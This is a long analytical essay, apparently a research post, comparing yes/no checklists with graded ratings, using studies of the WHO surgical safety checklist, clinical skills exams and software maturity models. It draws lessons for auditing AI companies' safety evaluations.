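The design was weak because it had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so the checklist's measured effect would include any other improvement over the same months. The researchers had also told each local team where its care was deficient before asking it to use the checklist. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room didn't explain the result, but staff could feel watched without one.

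The researchers kept the study under a year to limit the effect of gradual improvements in surgery. A longer record from Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight hospitals in the study, suggests this concern was justified. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 study there by Moore and colleagues, which compared about 9,500 patients before the checklist with 10,600 after it. The 90-day death rate was 4% before and 3% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and outcomes were improving both before and after the hospital introduced the checklist.

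### No clear effect in Ontario

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

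The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out the halving seen in 2009, but a 20% reduction would save about 14 lives in every 10,000 operations.

The checklist had a smaller effect in Ontario than in the 2009 study even among patients who stayed in hospital. Their death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the 2009 study, and it fell only to 1.58%. Ontario's patients were at lower risk overall, since six in ten went home the same day, compared with one in ten in the 2009 study, but that doesn't explain the smaller effect.

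Critics blamed poor implementation. The province hadn't required team training, although almost all the hospitals had run some kind of programme to introduce the checklist. WHO's *Implementation manual* (2009) lists training, coaching, local leaders and continuing feedback among the conditions for success. In a reply to the critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues point out that few people considered that the early studies might have overestimated the benefit. They argue that the checklist's parts could not together have halved deaths, and that several of those parts were already standard practice in North America.

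### Norway's trial and Scotland's national records

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stronger test in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some specialties use the checklist while others still work without it, so the researchers can partly separate its effect from changes that affect everyone over time.

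Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all operations after the switch was 12.4%, still a large improvement. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

The 11.5% and 12.4% figures together imply a complication rate of about 15% when teams skipped some or all of the checklist. That is well below 19.9%, so completing the whole checklist can't fully explain the drop. Most of these teams had used part of the checklist, which may have helped. The mix of operations had also changed, with far more orthopaedic surgery and less heart and chest surgery, which has many more complications. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this change and for the passage of time, and the effect remained. But the study covered only five specialties, and the researchers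 did not calculate how similar the outcomes were within each one, so the result is probably less certain than you would expect from a study of thousands of patients.

*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) later examined how the checklist might have worked in three of the specialties. It found that the share of operations with antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, while infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Better timing can't explain much of that fall, because even if a well-timed dose prevented 88% of infections, the top of the range that Haynes and colleagues cite, the change would reduce infections by only about 15%. Staff also used warming blankets more often, which may have helped. Better communication could explain some of the rest, as could patient differences that the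 analysis didn't remove.

Scotland's records cover a much longer period. Ramsay and colleagues (2019), one of the studies in Qaiser and colleagues' review, found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. The death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a national patient safety programme, and other changes in surgery could have contributed.

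The Ontario and Scottish results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. The two periods in the Ontario study were centred nine months apart, so a fall of 0.06 points equals about 0.08 points a year, roughly Scotland's pace while its hospitals were introducing the checklist. The Scottish study covered many more years, which made it easier to distinguish a small fall from chance but also left more time for other things to change.

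### What the reviews count

de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies. Of the 20 that measured complications, ten found a significant fall and one a significant rise. Of the 18 that measured deaths, four found a significant fall and one a significant rise. They found no significant fall in deaths in any study from a developed country, and warned that many of the apparent benefits could come from changes over time, confounding factors and journals' preference for positive results.

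The review seems to have matched the eight hospitals of the 2009 study to the wrong countries. For example, it lists Jordan for the hospital where the death rate fell from 1.0% to zero, but Haynes and colleagues put that hospital in a high-income country. The broad pattern still holds after the correction, because the combined death rate at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

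Qaiser and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from 13 studies, reporting that deaths decreased in 12. But this counts any decrease, however small. The exception must be a Swiss study in which the death rate rose from 4.3% to 5.8%, so the 12 include the Ontario study, whose researchers found no significant effect.

The second randomised trial in de Jager and colleagues' review covered 700 patients in India. Deaths fell significantly, from 10% to 5.7%, but the drop in the overall complication rate, from 52% to 46%, was not significant. The death rate shows how different these patients were from those in Ontario.

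Newer research often studies the checklist together with other measures. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020), for example, reports a non-randomised trial that combined it with a second set of surgical checklists. Hospitals are still trying to get staff to use the checklist, as in the Croatian study *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (2025), which again has a before-and-after design.

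The checklist probably reduces complications when hospitals introduce it with training and support. In well-equipped hospitals, any effect on deaths is probably much smaller than the halving reported in 2009.

### A record that nearly everyone passes

These studies measure the effects of adopting the checklist, not whether the yes/no record of its use can identify the safer hospitals. In Ontario, someone in the operating room, often a nurse, decides whether the team completed the checklist, and each hospital reports the percentage of operations in which it did. According to Urbach and colleagues, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% for January to June 2013, and the lowest figure was 91.6%.

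A measure can predict differences in outcomes only if it varies. If every hospital reports 100% compliance with the checklist, the hospital with the most deaths has the same score as the one with the fewest, and the correlation between compliance and deaths can't be calculated.

The difference between using the checklist in 99% and 100% of operations is too small to detect in a hospital's deaths. Even if skipping the checklist doubled a patient's risk of death from 0.7% to 1.4%, a hospital that skipped it in 1% of operations would have only one extra death in about 14,000 operations. The median hospital in the Ontario study, which performed about 2,600 operations a year, would take more than five years to perform that many. About a hundred patients would have died in that time anyway, so nobody could pick out the extra death.

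If the quality of checklist use correlated at 0.50 with patients' outcomes, a record that separated only the worst 1% of cases from the rest would correlate with outcomes at about 0.13, by MacCallum and colleagues' formula. The correlation would be lower if nurses misidentified the worst cases.

When the record of checklist use does vary between facilities, it can at least be associated with outcomes. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* (2022), a survey of hospitals and other health facilities in Ethiopia, reports deaths around the time of surgery at 17% of 135 facilities that used the checklist and 43% of 30 that did not. The checklist may not be the reason, because better-run facilities are probably more likely to adopt it, and a facility's chance of having at least one death also depends on how many operations it does and how risky they are. Even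 if the checklist doesn't cause the difference, an inspector can still use the record to decide where to look first if facilities without a checklist tend to be worse run.

*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (Mejia, de Mendonça and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Brazilian heart hospital increased use of its adapted checklist from 58% of operations in 2015 to 100% in 2019, while mortality fell from 7.49% to 3.13%. The hospital had also started a wider quality programme in 2015, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist. Between 2018 and 2019, mortality fell by a third, although checklist use rose only from 94% to 100%. Even at 100% use, teams completed an average of 3.9 of the checklist's five phases, so a graded measure could still show improvement after a yes/no record of use had reached 100%.

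### What observers saw

In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then had operating-room staff observe 854 operations at ten hospitals without the surgical teams' knowledge. The table lists some of the steps the checklist required before the first cut and how often the teams did each one.

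| What the team was supposed to do | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Confirm the patient and the procedure | 95–99% |
| Confirm the site of the operation, where relevant | 91% |
| Stop other activity | 77% |
| Discuss the anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Display essential scans | 36% |
| Introduce themselves | 30% |
| Discuss expected blood loss | 19% |
| Discuss how long the operation would take | 16% |

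The teams nearly always confirmed the patient and the procedure, but usually skipped the items that required a conversation. If the checklist works mainly by making the team talk, a tick is least reliable for the items that matter most. Some omissions may have been harmless, since colleagues who work together every day don't need introductions, and blood loss is rarely a concern in a short routine operation. The study didn't measure patients' outcomes, so it can't show which omissions mattered.

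Biffl and colleagues also describe earlier studies that found similar gaps. At five British hospitals, official audits recorded the checklist in 95% of cases, but observers of 294 operations saw active participation in 73% and heard all the required information in only 55%. In another study, staff documented the pre-incision part as complete in every case, but they had skipped most of the items or not carried them out as designed.

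The staff who filled in these records may have been honest. "Used the checklist" is a yes/no criterion, but the answer depends on a threshold, and a nurse can reasonably count a checklist as used when the team has done most of it. In the 2019 Norwegian analysis, Haugen and colleagues also had to choose a threshold, and they counted a paper checklist as used if staff had marked more than 60% of its items. When the paper and electronic records disagreed, they preferred the electronic one, which was stricter.

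A yes/no measure can cover more than whether a box was ticked. *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* (2015) used observers to record whether the team completed every required item, whether everyone was present and whether they took an active part. An operation passed only if it met all three conditions. The result is still yes or no, but an independent observer decides it by watching the team, and far fewer operations are likely to pass than if a ticked box were enough.

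### Why skipped checklists go with more deaths

Comparing operations with full and partial checklists seems to get around the lack of variation between hospitals. In 2012 van Klei and colleagues did this at a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that in this study, compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when the team completed it fully, 16% higher when they completed part of it (a difference that could be chance) and 57% higher when they did none of it.

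Skipping the checklist should at worst return patients to the risk they faced before it existed, so most of the 57% increase probably reflects differences between the patients being compared. When someone is bleeding to death, the team may have no time for a checklist, and the patient is also much more likely to die.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be even if the checklist does nothing. Suppose 800 patients have planned operations with a 1% risk of death and 200 have emergency operations with an 11% risk, so 30 of the 1,000 die. Teams fully complete the checklist in 380 of the planned operations but only 10 of the emergencies, or 39% overall, as at the Dutch hospital. About 1.3% of the patients with a full checklist would die, compared with 4.1% of the rest.

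Statisticians can adjust for emergencies and recorded illnesses, but not for everything the surgical team can see. A more reliable comparison includes everyone who had surgery after the Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, whether or not the team used it. De Jager and colleagues report that, on this basis, the hospital's death rate fell from 3.13% to 2.85%, and the odds of death were 15% lower after adjustment for differences between patients. This benefit is plausible and much smaller than 77%.

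The checklist may still be useful in emergencies. *Surgical checklists* (2013), an article on human factors, cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%. In Ontario, the death rate after emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, which was not statistically significant.

### Completed checks at an AI company

Evidence that the surgical checklist reduces complications supports giving the people who test and release AI models a list of steps to go through together, provided they have the training and time to use it properly. It is not evidence that yes/no criteria are good for judging safety, because the surgical checklist is mainly a reminder.

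The compliance record is closer to what an outsider sees of an AI company. If every developer reports that it completed all its required tests before release, the reports can't show which developer is safer. A tick can also cover very different work. For example, the weak capability evaluations that Anthropic ran in its framework's first year would still have earned a tick.

The Colorado method would be more informative. An auditor could watch a sample of the evaluations, record which steps the staff carried out, and note whether the people who could delay a release took part in the discussion. Biffl and colleagues kept their observers secret so that the teams wouldn't change their behaviour. Secrecy would be harder at an AI company, but an auditor could choose the sample without warning.

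Comparing thoroughly checked AI models with less thoroughly checked ones would have the same problem as the Dutch study. If companies skip checks when they rush to release a powerful model, the checks will look more effective than they are. They could also look less effective than they are, because the most capable models get the most testing and may still have the most incidents. Companies' safety grades could be biased in the same way.

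## Clinical skills exams scored both ways

Clinical skills exams allow a more direct comparison of yes/no and graded scoring than studies of the surgical checklist, which mostly compared hospitals or periods rather than two ways of scoring the same operation. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between timed stations and carry out a medical task at each, often on an actor or a mannequin. Examiners often mark the same performance with both a yes/no checklist of steps and a graded overall rating. Because the candidate, the task and usually the examiner are the same, any difference between the marks comes mainly from the scoring methods.

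However, examiners using a checklist judge specific actions and choose between two answers, while those giving an overall rating make a broad judgement and have more than two options. If ratings do better, either the broader judgement or the extra options could be the reason.

### One catheter, two forms

In *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues, 2011), two trained examiners marked videos of 34 first-year residents placing a central venous catheter in a mannequin's neck. To place one, a doctor punctures a large vein with a needle, threads a guidewire into the vein and slides the catheter in over the wire. The examiners used a ten-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a nine-line graded form. The table compares the longer checklist with the graded form.

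| Part of the task | 21-item checklist, yes or no | Graded form |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | Numbed the skin; numbed the deeper tissue | How good the pain relief was |
| Sterility | Kept everything sterile | How good the sterile technique was |
| Handling | Never let go of the guidewire | From awkward movements to fluid ones |
| Planning | No item | From frequent stops to effortless progress |
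| Whole performance | Percentage of items done | 1 (not competent to work alone) to 6 (above average) |

The examiners judged 13 residents not competent, scoring them 1 or 2 on the last line. Eleven of the 13 had scored at least 80% on the checklists (the paper's table of pass marks implies ten). Five of the eleven had broken sterility, four had let go of the wire (typically for about half a minute), and two had made more than six attempts to enter the vein. Raising the pass mark on the ten-item checklist to 90% would have failed seven of the 13, but also four of the 21 competent residents.

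The study judged the checklists against the overall rating, so they could at best match it. But the errors were serious regardless of that rating, and two of the three kinds were already on the longer checklist. Each item there was worth less than five percentage points, so a resident could let go of the wire and still score 95%. Making sterility and control of the wire must-pass items might have caught up to nine of the eleven. Ma and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it might also have failed some residents the examiners considered competent. Still, most of the checklist's failure here came from adding up the items, not from their yes/no form.

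The two examiners' checklist totals were also more consistent, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. They reached a κ of only 0.52 when judging whether a resident was competent.

A larger study did not replicate that last result. Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues, including Ma, collected 218 videos of 47 residents for *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures* (2015). Again, a high checklist score did not rule out incompetence, and examiners usually cited significant errors when they failed someone. This time, the examiners' most consistent judgement was their overall yes/no decision on whether a resident was competent, on which they agreed almost perfectly (κ of 0.84 to 1.00, depending on the procedure). They agreed less on the graded form as a whole than on the checklists. Experts may differ over whether a performance deserves a 4 or a 5 and still agree that it was safe.

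Examiners using a checklist also can't penalise an error that its writers left out. AHRQ PSNet's *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that many such checklists omitted safety steps like handwashing. Changing how much each item counts matters mainly near the pass mark. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, changing the weights affected about 30% of borderline candidates but 3% of candidates overall.

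### The average over 45 studies

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both methods to score simulated medical tasks, with 1,819 trainees in all. The checklists averaged 19 items and the global rating scales averaged six.

In the 16 studies that reported it, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.76. Squaring this gives 0.58, so one score accounts for 58% of the variation in the other. The two forms could still disagree about many candidates. If both scores follow a bell curve and each form passes the better half, the share of candidates who get the same verdict from both is:

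$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.76)}{\pi} \approx 0.77$$

More than one in five candidates would therefore pass on one form and fail on the other. The real overlap between the forms may be even smaller, because in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both, and a good impression of the candidate could raise both marks.

The review also pooled three kinds of reliability. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

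| What was consistent | Checklists | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from different examiners | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Scores at different stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |
| Scores on different items | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |

Examiners agreed with each other almost equally well on both kinds of form. A figure of 0.81 means, roughly, that 81% of the variation in scores reflects differences between candidates and the rest reflects examiners and chance. Both figures may overstate the forms' reliability, because many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experienced doctors, who are easy to tell apart.

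The figure for stations shows how far candidates who do well on one task also do well on others. Here the ratings had an advantage with practical consequences. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a checklist exam with a reliability of 0.69 would reach 0.80 if it had this many times as many stations:

$$\frac{0.80 \times (1 - 0.69)}{0.69 \times (1 - 0.80)} \approx 1.8$$

An exam that needs ten stations with ratings would need about 18 with checklists to be equally reliable. But nearly all the multi-station exams used the same rating form at every station and a different checklist for each task, and Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the gap. Scores can also be consistent across stations because of something irrelevant, such as a confident manner that impresses every examiner.

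The figure for items matters least, because a resident may wash well and aim the needle badly, and even a good checklist that records both will have a low figure.

### A checklist that examiners disagreed about

Some checklists do much worse than this average. Dutch family-practice residents must pass a 15-minute simulated emergency before training in an emergency department. The examiner records whether each of up to 11 critical decisions, such as recognising a blocked airway, was correct and whether it was made in time. The examiner also rates nine skills from 1 to 7 and overall performance from 1 to 10.

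Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, asked eight examiners to independently mark videos of 22 residents. The examiners' agreement on the checklist was 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness, compared with 0.50 on the overall rating. The average of four examiners' overall ratings would be reliable enough for such an exam, while the checklist would need five examiners for timeliness and 13 for correctness. However, the graded ratings of communication had the lowest agreement of all, at 0.27.

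The examiners came from different specialties and said afterwards that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. In the two scenarios used for the videos, residents had met 92% and 96% of the checklist at the original exam. Such uniform results also lower reliability figures, as they did in the Heidelberg exams.

Across the study's 144 residents, checklist scores correlated only 0.19 with overall ratings. That figure combines four scenarios of very unequal difficulty. Residents averaged 40% on one checklist and over 90% on the other three, while their overall ratings hardly differed between scenarios. The published averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 within a scenario, still far below the 0.76 in the review.

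Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that checklists in general should be replaced by broader ratings. Their study covered one course, with one scenario per resident, which is too little evidence for so broad a claim when Ilgen and colleagues found an average of 0.81. It does show that examiners can still disagree about a criterion written as yes or no.

### A middle answer for each step

To find out what extra levels on a scale contribute, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only the number of possible answers. Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*. Four specialists scored videos of 23 doctors, students and other staff each putting a breathing tube into a mannequin of a newborn. They used two versions of the same 22-item checklist, one with only "done" and "not done" and one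 that added a middle answer for steps done partly or with a prompt.

Agreement between the specialists was 0.64 with two possible answers and 0.58 with three. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, which counts "done" against "partly done" as just as large a disagreement as "done" against "not done". But the middle answer also added almost no information about who was better. The two totals had a correlation of 0.98, though this was probably raised somewhat by having the same people fill in both versions. The two-answer total was slightly closer to the specialists' overall ratings (0.85 against 0.79).

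Learners can still use a middle answer to see which steps to practise. But having one seems to make little difference to how people rank on a long checklist. Similarly, reducing SaferAI's seven-step scale to yes or no left its ranking of AI companies almost unchanged.

### Whether checklists penalise experts

Many medical educators believe that checklists fail to measure expertise. Beginners work through a procedure step by step, while experts see what the situation requires and skip the rest. Experts would then get lower marks on a checklist that rewards thoroughness, even when their work is as good or better. Similarly, a company could lose marks on a safety checklist if it protects its models by a method the list doesn't mention.

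In Johnston and colleagues' study, people who had done 30 to 100 successful intubations averaged 77% on the two-answer checklist, while those who had done more averaged only 58%. Adding a middle answer narrowed the gap only slightly, with averages of 78% and 62%. If the checklist was unfair to experts, the problem was the steps it listed, not its yes/no form.

The checklist may have been fair to the senior doctors. Johnston and colleagues write that the most experienced people did well on the overall ratings, but they give no figures for that group, and a correlation of 0.85 between the ratings and the checklist limits how far the two could differ. Senior doctors may also have been out of practice. Skipping the preparation can also be a real fault, because it leaves the doctor unready for a difficult intubation.

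In 2019, Wood and Pugh tested the belief more broadly, pointing out that it rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklist scores and ratings for hospital residents in their first to fourth years of training, at 27 stations from three rounds of an exam. The predicted pattern, in which ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not, appeared at one station. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Because the residents were in their fourth year at most, the results are weak evidence about doctors with decades of practice.

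Ilgen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from many more studies. Checklists and ratings usually separated levels of training equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the rating. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a 2013 study of 45 doctors doing heart ultrasounds, reports that its checklist also distinguished levels of expertise and attributes this to scoring each item on a five-point scale. Many yes/no checklists also distinguish levels of expertise, so the five-point scale may not have been necessary.

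### An exam that every student passed

Most of these studies involved practice exams or volunteers. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) examined a final exam that 36 medical students in Rwanda had to pass to graduate. At each of 15 stations, an examiner completed a checklist worth 20 marks and then rated the student as failed, borderline or passed.

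The two scores, averaged over the whole exam, had a correlation of 0.92, and all 36 students passed on both. Because no one failed, this is little evidence of whether the forms would agree on a weak student. At individual stations, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.87, and at two stations it couldn't be calculated because every student got the top rating. The graded form was the coarser of the two here. Examiners gave 540 ratings, of which 469 were "passed", 65 were "borderline" and six were "failed".

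Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise those six failures because, by their account, no student scored below the 64.4% pass mark on any station's checklist. They conclude that ratings detect weak performances that checklists miss. But the absence of checklist failures is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Checklist scores at the hardest station averaged 73.3% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so if they were normally distributed, about seven of the 36 students would have scored below the pass mark. Either the scores bunched unusually just above the pass mark, or the comparison used station averages instead of individual students' scores. If some students did score below it, the checklists may have flagged more weak performances than the ratings did.

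### From exam scores to patients

These results do not show which form better predicts patient outcomes, and Ilgen and colleagues found little evidence about the consequences of either. By early 2013, only five studies had related scores on simulated tasks to patient outcomes. The pooled correlation was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.47. Training research also suggests that much of the skill people show on a simulator does not benefit patients. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, report that such training has a large effect on measured skill but only a small one on patients.

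The best outcome data come from graded ratings of real operations. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, which reduces the size of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. Among 10,343 patients, the complication rate was 14.5% for the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Each quarter contained only five surgeons, who may have differed in other ways too, but few safety assessments of any kind have shown such a large difference in outcomes.

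Counting specific errors can also help predict patient outcomes. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, a 2021 review, reports that patients in one set of 175 filmed bowel operations had more early complications when observers had recorded more errors. In a separate set of 61 stomach operations, a low graded skill score was associated with about six times the odds of a major problem. Because the operations differed, these results can't show which method predicts better. AHRQ PSNet's *Physician scores on a national clinical skills examination as predictors of complaints* summarises Canadian research in which doctors with lower communication scores drew more patient complaints years later, but it doesn't compare yes/no marks with graded ones.

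The examiners in these studies were mostly doctors judging a procedure they knew well and could watch from start to finish. Even so, after two hours of training, the four specialists in the intubation study initially matched the reference answers only moderately. Few people have comparable experience of judging whether an AI company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that examiners may need less training to use checklists, which would favour checklists where experts are scarce, but say this needs more research.

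Exam candidates also have fewer ways to game the result than a company that assesses itself. A student can memorise the likely checklist, a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues mention, or try to charm the examiner. But students don't write the items, choose the pass mark or change either as the exam approaches.

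## Capability maturity levels in software

A government that buys custom software has to choose a contractor before the software exists. In the 1980s, software projects were often very late and cost twice their budget. Successful projects could depend on a few exceptional people who might not work on the next one. The US government asked for a way to judge its software contractors, and in November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Defense Department funds, began to develop one.

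The Software Engineering Institute (1987) proposed five levels of maturity based on the principle of statistical control, under which work repeated in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result. Later that year, *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) added a questionnaire. According to *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993), the institute meant the questionnaire as a simple way to find weaknesses, but people too often treated it as the whole model.

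The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) is much more detailed. It predicts that as an organisation's level rises, its projects will finish closer to their planned dates and budgets, with less variation, and become cheaper, faster and less prone to defects. Researchers have compared some of these predictions with later results.

### Five levels made of yes/no answers

| Level | What the organisation does | Areas it must satisfy |
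|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Improvises, and relies on talented individuals | None |
| 2, Repeatable | Plans each project and tracks its cost and schedule | Six, including project planning and quality assurance |
| 3, Defined | Adapts one documented process to every project | Seven, including staff training and peer review |
| 4, Managed | Measures its work and keeps the results within set limits | Two, on controlling processes and product quality by numbers |
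| 5, Optimizing | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and improve its processes | Three, including defect prevention |

An organisation satisfies one of the 18 areas only by meeting every goal in it. To reach a level, it must satisfy all the areas for that level and the levels below, so level 3 requires 13 areas. A company with excellent training and peer reviews but poor project plans is at level 1, the same as a company that does nothing well.

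Paulk and colleagues accepted that a level 1 company can benefit from peer reviews, but they justified this strictness by arguing that without basic project management the company will drop them when a deadline approaches. The questionnaire used a similar standard. Rose-Hulman's *Software Process Maturity Questionnaire* (2005), a shortened version of one from 1994, allows the answers "yes", "no", "does not apply" and "don't know". A practice that staff follow frequently but omit under difficult circumstances counts as a "no".

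The questionnaire was only the start of an appraisal. A trained team used the answers to decide what to investigate, then visited the site, interviewed staff and read documents. It judged whether the organisation met the goals of each area and drew up a profile of the results. The goals left room for interpretation. For example, one was that the project's "activities and commitments are planned and documented", and the team had to decide how much planning was enough.

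The profile contains far more information than the level. A buyer who sees only "level 1" can't tell whether the company failed one area or all of them. Readers could recover much of the detail lost to yes/no answers from the full list, as they could with SaferAI's 65 criteria, but the minimum rule discards that detail.

In 2000, a team from government, industry and the Software Engineering Institute published Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which combined software with systems engineering and kept the five levels. The institute trained and authorised the lead appraisers.

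### Severe defects at one firm

The most detailed test of the levels covers one large inventory system that a technology company built over twenty years. During the work, the company rose from level 1 to level 5, as appraised by outside teams. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from the system in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012). Testers found 6,190 of these during development, and users found the other 1,355 once the software was in use. A defect was severe if it crashed the program or disabled an important function, and minor if it was a small error or a cosmetic fault.

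They estimated the probability that a given defect was severe. For defects found during development, the relevant part of their model is:

$$P(\text{severe}) = \Phi(0.275 - 0.069m + 0.142ma + \dots)$$

Here $m$ is how far the maturity level was above average and $a$ is how far the ambiguity of the customer's requirements was above average, on a scale from 1 to 5. $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability using the normal curve, and the dots stand for the other terms, such as size and complexity. On an average project, one extra level of maturity reduced the probability by about 2.7 percentage points.

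The positive 0.142 means that this benefit shrinks as requirements become more ambiguous. One extra level changes the total by $-0.069 + 0.142a$, where $a$ is the number of points by which ambiguity exceeds the average. The change reaches zero when $a$ is about half a point, and the model implies no benefit beyond that. A disciplined process can help people build what the customer asked for, but it helps less when the request is unclear.

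For defects found by users, the coefficient for maturity was much larger, at −0.370, or about 14 percentage points per level. The effect of ambiguity on this benefit was close to zero (0.005) and not statistically significant. Ambiguity therefore limited the benefit only for defects found during development.

The table shows the model's estimates of the share of defects that were severe. "High" and "low" here mean only moderately above and below average.

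| Type of project | During development, level 1 → 5 | In use, level 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% → 53% | 80% → 26% |
| Low ambiguity | 64% → 47% | 78% → 24% |
| High ambiguity | 63% → 59% | 82% → 29% |
| Low complexity | 61% → 60% | 77% → 37% |
| High complexity | 66% → 45% | 83% → 17% |
| Small | 58% → 61% | 79% → 33% |
| Large | 69% → 44% | 81% → 20% |

The development results depend heavily on the statistical model. Without adjustment, the correlation between maturity and severity was only −0.01 for development defects, compared with −0.15 for defects in use. The effect during development was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for size, complexity and ambiguity. It became significant only when they let the benefit of maturity vary with those three factors. The defects also came from only about 70 products, judging by the averages the researchers report. Defects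 in the same product are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence may be weaker than the number of defects suggests.

The share of severe defects can also fall without their number falling. If a firm recorded 60 severe defects and 40 minor ones, then got better at noticing minor ones and recorded 60 severe and 90 minor, the severe share would fall from 60% to 40% with no improvement in safety. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier research to show that the total number of defects falls as well.

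Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter published one of those earlier studies in 2000. El Emam and Birk (1999) summarise what appears to be an advance version in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*. In the study, higher maturity was associated with fewer defects per unit of code during system and acceptance testing. Higher maturity by itself increased effort, but the better quality reduced rework enough that total effort fell.

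*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) followed about 33 products over 12 years, from development through customer acceptance to use. Higher maturity was associated with higher quality at every stage, and products that started with few defects tended to keep that advantage. However, the direct link between maturity and quality in use was only just statistically significant. The products came from the systems integration division of a technology company, and Harter and colleagues describe the firm in the 2012 study the same way. If it was the same firm, the studies partly re-examine one company's history.

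### Results from other organisations

El Emam and Birk tested ISO/IEC 15504, a related international standard then still in development. Assessors rate each process separately instead of giving the whole organisation a single level. For each process, they decide whether the organisation has achieved each of several attributes fully, largely, partially or not at all. One weak area therefore doesn't hide strength everywhere else.

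The researchers looked at three processes in projects from several countries: design, coding, and integration and testing. They compared the ratings for each process with six results, such as meeting the budget and satisfying the customer. That gave 18 possible links for large organisations and 18 for small ones. They counted a link only if its correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

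In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, seven links passed, five of them for design. In smaller organisations, only the link between design and meeting the schedule passed. The ratings may be less suitable for small organisations, or formal processes may matter less there. The samples were also small, with 14 to 27 projects behind each result. The assessment's sponsor usually rated the project's performance, so a belief in the value of good processes could have influenced the answers.

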